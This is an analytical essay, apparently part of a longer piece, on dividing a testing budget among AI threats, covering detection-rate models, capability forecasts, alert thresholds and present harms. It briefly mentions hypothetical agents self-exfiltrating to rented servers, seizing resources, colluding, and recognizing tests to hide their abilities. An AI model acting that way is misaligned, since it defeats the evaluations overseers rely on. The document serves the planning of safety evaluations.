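Repeated tests for the same threat find fewer and fewer new faults, so B shouldn't get all the money even though it ranks higher. Suppose each further $10 million spent on B buys an independent test that finds 10% of the faults that earlier tests missed. Successive tests then score 4.5, 4.1, 3.6, 3.3, 3.0, 2.7 and just under 2.4. A funder with $65 million would buy six tests for B and then one for A. If B's chance is only 0.5%, the funder should buy the test for A, then two for B, and keep the other $40 million, because every further test would score below 1.

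### How a set of tests can miss a danger

The 10% chance of finding Threat B was a guess. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer a way to think about where such a number comes from. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, which runs from 0 to 10 in their illustrations. Agents move up the scale as they improve, and testers estimate their current level as the highest that any test has demonstrated. They assume that tests give no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

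Test sensitivity, written r(u), is the rate at which a set of tests detects danger at level u. To get from this rate to a chance of failure, divide the scale into thin slices. The tests in a slice of width du detect the danger with a chance of about r(u) du. The chance that every slice between level x and the agent's real level Y fails to detect anything is the product of all the individual chances of failure, which comes to

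F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from x to Y.

This is the chance that testers put the danger no higher than x when it is really at Y.

Bova and colleagues use the formula to measure three kinds of failure. Bias is the average distance between the estimate and the truth. With a constant sensitivity of k, it settles at about 1/k, so tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 end up giving estimates about two units too low. Lag is the time between agents crossing a danger threshold and a test revealing it, assuming danger rises by one unit per period. The chance of a miss is the probability that no test ever reveals the crossing, even when agents reach the top of the scale.

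In the illustrations, the threshold is at level 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results.

| | Stronger tests: chance of a miss | Stronger tests: average lag | Weaker tests: chance of a miss | Weaker tests: average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity | almost zero | 0.5 | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 | about 40% | 1.27 |

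The drop in sensitivity represents testers who ran out of money for harder tests soon after the threshold. With the weaker tests, it raises the chance of a miss from under 10% to about 40%. The average lag gets shorter because many late detections become misses, which the average excludes, so the shorter lag is not an improvement. If the threshold itself lies above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both sets of tests.

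The formula also separates the effects of how much sensitivity there is and where it lies. Let S be the total sensitivity between the threshold and the top of the scale. Once agents reach the top, the chance of a miss is

exp(−S)

so only the total matters. In the weaker case with the drop, S is 0.5 for the unit just above the threshold plus 0.1 for each of the four units after it, or 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 41%. Now move the most sensitive unit to the top of the scale. The total is still 0.9 and the chance of a miss is still 41%. But the chance of detecting the crossing within one unit of the threshold falls from 39% to 10%, and the average lag rises from 1.3 to 3.0. A funder that cares about lead time should therefore concentrate its tests just above the threshold, even though tests higher up would reduce the chance of a miss by as much.

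Each further percentage-point reduction in the chance of a miss also costs more. Every additional 0.69 of total sensitivity halves that chance, so going from 40% to 20% takes as much extra sensitivity as going from 20% to 10%. Reaching 10% takes a total of about 2.3. If costs stay the same, a funder that builds this up in one year must spend about five times as much that year as one that spreads the work over five. The one-year funder also has less information about how fast the danger is growing.

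### Harder tests and tests near the frontier

Bova and colleagues advise against spending the whole testing budget just above the threshold when the threshold is still some way off. Testers who look only for agents crossing it don't see agents approaching it, and a funder may cut the budget after years without findings. The threshold may also be set too high, so that serious harm happens before agents reach it.

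If testers spend their whole budget on dangers close to what agents can already do, their errors can accumulate. They use their last estimate of agents' abilities to decide what to test next, so if that estimate was too low, they will aim the next tests too low. They are also likely to struggle to notice a sudden jump in ability.

The advice is therefore to fund some tests near the current frontier and some harder ones in every period. Tests near the frontier show how fast the danger is rising, while the harder ones limit how late testers can be in noticing that agents have crossed the threshold. Competition between developers makes this split harder to sustain. In one simulation, developers test heavily at first and then cut back under market pressure. Their early tests stay accurate until agents, close to the threshold, become too capable for them to measure. People could trust the tests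 most just before they fail, because the tests had been accurate until then.

This seems right as general advice, but a funder can't use the model to decide how to divide $65 million. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers purely for illustration. They also found it hard to infer the sensitivities of real tests by Apollo Research and METR from the published results, since testers combine several kinds of score, and false alarms do occur.

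A single scale of danger is also a poor fit for Threats A and B, because an agent that can't hack may still be good at colluding. The worst dangers may come from combinations of skills that are fairly harmless separately. The formula also treats failures in different slices as independent. If one team builds all the tests from the same mistaken idea of how an agent would seize resources, the tests will tend to fail together, and the chance of a miss will be higher than exp(−S). The tests will also tend to fail together if an agent recognizes them and hides what it can do. The risk of shared failures gives funders a good reason to pay two teams that disagree with each other.

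### Forecasts of what agents will be able to do

A funder needs to forecast how capable frontier models will be when a test is ready. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. The chosen method uses a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its score on a particular test from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots and choose the better one.

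The researchers checked the methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A slightly more accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, needed results that weren't available for every leading model. Some of these checks covered only two months, so they provide little evidence of how accurate a three-year forecast would be.

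The forecasts for January 2026 can now be graded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

| Test | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
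| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters did well on the whole, but both forecasts for hacking were 16 to 20 points too low, and hacking is the skill in the table that matters most for Threat B. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match the expert score on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched it about a year before the central estimate, although the result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of the agents.

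People in the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance for autonomy, and both rose. The median forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was 30%, and that rating rose too. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help people with little training. Some forecasters had also expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results.

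In an earlier tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, underestimated AI progress more than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI later achieved on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The median forecasts were still low in a more recent panel, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but forecasters disagreed widely. The top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030.

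The forecasts have erred in both directions. The survey's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters behind a well-known scenario of rapid progress concede that AI had sped up software research less than they predicted, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their forecast. A funder that moved every forecast date earlier could end up with tests for agents that don't exist yet.

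Forecasts of when AI will reach a broad milestone are much less reliable than forecasts of its test scores next year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts' estimated date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 between surveys. A funder shouldn't use an estimate that can move by 48 years to decide when to start testing.

The data behind the forecasts are also thin. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled data on 62 AI systems, only seven of which had both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR task horizon. One METR programme supplied 73% of the measurements Costa counted, so an error in its methods could affect most of the evidence. Changing a test can also distort a trend. Among the seven systems that METR measured with two versions of its tasks,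 when the horizon doubled on the older version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the newer one.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to METR's trend, which is that METR inferred exponential growth from a close fit to the data without numerically ruling out other curves. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives the trend some support. It estimates task difficulty from how AI models perform, so it doesn't need new human timings, and it also finds exponential growth, with the length of tasks that models can complete doubling about every six months. That is slower than the four months reported by Trout and colleagues, and the difference matters a good deal for planning.

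These forecasts all concern skills. A model's tendencies change less regularly than its skills, so the forecasts help much more with scheduling capability evaluations than propensity tests.

### From a list of threats to a budget

A funder would begin by listing threats in enough detail for someone to test them. For example, "an agent rents a server with stolen money and moves its own files there" is specific enough, but "loss of control" is too vague. The list should include threats to people who aren't customers, because firms are most likely to leave those out.

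For each threat, the funder would then estimate a range for when it might arrive and for how long repairs would take. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report prepared largely by researchers in Beijing, similarly ranks dangers by urgency and possible consequences. Its definition of urgency includes the time left to intervene as well as the harm already happening, so a danger can be urgent before it has hurt anyone. The report recommends red teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment for dangers that are urgent and could do widespread, irreversible harm, and long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly. It deliberately sets no numerical limits, which avoids false precision but gives a funder no way to choose between two threats in the same category. That choice still requires some version of the score.

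Next, the funder would reserve a share of the budget for distant threats. Otherwise, every new incident gives people a good reason to move money to whatever has just gone wrong, and distant threats have no victims to argue for them. Part of the reserve should pay for methods that don't work yet, since those take longest to build. A funder might start with 30% and change it as evidence comes in. The right share can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on guesses like the 2% for Threat B.

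The funder also needs to decide in advance what would make it review the plan. One developer, in a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level so that a model can't reach that level before the next assessment. The developer says it may test more often if progress speeds up. The paper gave the developer only 24% for its monitoring against thresholds, partly because the developer hadn't justified its claim to test as hard as a determined attacker would.

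If an agent's task horizon is a fair guide to the danger, the alert should come at

alert level = danger level ÷ 2^((time between reviews + time for repairs) / doubling time)

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. The funder reviews its tests every six months and repairs take a year, so up to 18 months could pass between agents reaching the alert level and the repairs being finished. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every six months, it could grow eightfold in that time, so the alert should be set at 20 hours. If it doubles every four months, it could grow nearly 23-fold, so the alert should be set at about 7 hours. Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours early in 2026, so whether the alert should already have been triggered depends on which doubling time is right.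 Given how uncertain that is, the 7-hour alert seems better, because a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary review.

Other events should also trigger a review, such as a group of similar incidents, a new training method, or agents moving into power stations and hospitals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to keep revising their thresholds, since society's defenses will change along with AI. For quiet periods, Bova and colleagues suggest that testers write down what a new test should find if the current estimate is right and what it should find if the estimate is too low, then run the test and move money according to the result.

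Finally, a funder has to stop paying for some tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that testers should design an evaluation around a specific threat and the decision it will inform. Before renewing any grant, a funder can therefore ask which result would make somebody act differently. If every leading agent has passed a test for two years and nobody would restrict an agent that failed, the money could do more elsewhere. The same is true of a test that a developer runs only to explain away a bad result from another test.

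A funder who pays only for tests that inform decisions could apply that rule too strictly by dropping tests that no agent can yet pass. Repeating such a test shows when agents begin to improve, which helps the funder decide how much to spend on the next test. It can therefore be worth keeping if it is cheap.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying the chance of a harm by its size can give absurd results when the harm is large enough. Suppose someone claims there is a one-in-a-million chance that a new kind of agent will kill everyone. At $10 million per life, the loss of 8 billion lives is a harm of $80 quadrillion. With Threat B's other figures, a $10 million test would score 360, or 150 times as much as the test for Threat A. Even at a chance of one in a hundred million, it would score 3.6 and stay ahead. Nobody has evidence that could tell those two chances apart, so the budget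 would go to whoever imagined the largest disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him a huge but implausible reward.

A funder can limit the money misdirected by a bad estimate by capping the share of the budget that any one threat can get, at perhaps a fifth. This is better than capping the harm that the rule counts. A harm cap of $1 trillion would give the test for the new kind of agent a score of less than 0.01, but it would also count a disaster that kills 100,000 people as just as bad as one that kills everybody, which is hard to defend. The budget cap has a real drawback if the estimate for Threat B was good, because it would stop the funder from spending $60 million of its $65 million on that threat.

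The calculation also puts the chance of finding the fault at 10%, which is too high when nobody has described what the agent would do or how a tester would recognize it. For a danger that vague, the chance is close to zero, and the score falls with it. This seems the strongest reply, because it gives a reason to ignore unsupported claims without dismissing threats that testers can describe and look for.

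A 2% chance is also far higher than one in a million. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 2%. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enormously, but they aren't all tiny. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Most respondents had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI's dangers and progress, so their answers don't represent experts in general.

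Using ranges instead of single estimates gives further protection. If Threat B's chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, its score runs from 1.1 to 4.5, and the funder can see that its decision depends on this one number. The number may then be worth investigating before buying the test. Suppose the two ends of the range are equally likely, and $10 million would buy either one test for B or two tests for separate threats like A. Without more information, the funder chooses B and avoids an average of $28.1 million of harm. If a study could reveal B's true chance, the funder would choose B when the chance was 2% and the two tests for threats like A when it was 0.5%. This would avoid an average of $34.5 million of harm, so the study is worth up to $6.4 million. At a cost of $1 million, it would do more good per dollar than either testing option, though a real study would rarely give such a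 clear answer.

### People whom AI harms now

Money spent testing for the risks of 2030's agents can't help people whom AI harms today, some of whom need help badly. The World Internet Conference report cites an OECD monitor whose count of AI incidents and hazards in the news rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. Part of the rise may come from journalists paying more attention, as the report warns, but criminals already use faked voices and videos to defraud people, whereas Threat B may never have any victims.

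The ranking rule partly answers this objection. Threat A ranks below B only because firms would fund 80% of the work themselves, so its victims get most of their protection without public money. Many victims of present harms lack that protection, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased chatbot, who isn't the developer's customer. If firms would fund only 20% of the testing for Threat A, it would score 9.6, more than twice B's score. The rule therefore favors present harms that firms neglect over those they already deal with.

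A rule that measures harm in dollars can treat people unfairly. Stealing $500 from a poor household does far more damage than stealing it from a rich one, but the rule counts the two losses equally. A funder can give more weight to poor people's losses, as some governments do when they assess public projects. The funder should also ask whether present victims need a test at all. Someone who has already lost money to a faked voice may get more from a bank refund or a police investigation than from another evaluation.

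Some conflict remains after these corrections, so a funder might protect a share of the budget for each side, reserving 30% for distant threats and 30% for present harms that firms neglect, and divide the rest by score. On the original figures, moving $10 million from tests like B to tests like A increases expected harm by about $21 million, before allowing for diminishing returns. If B's chance is really 0.5%, the same move reduces expected harm by about $13 million. The protected share for present harms therefore also limits the damage if the funder has overestimated the distant threat.
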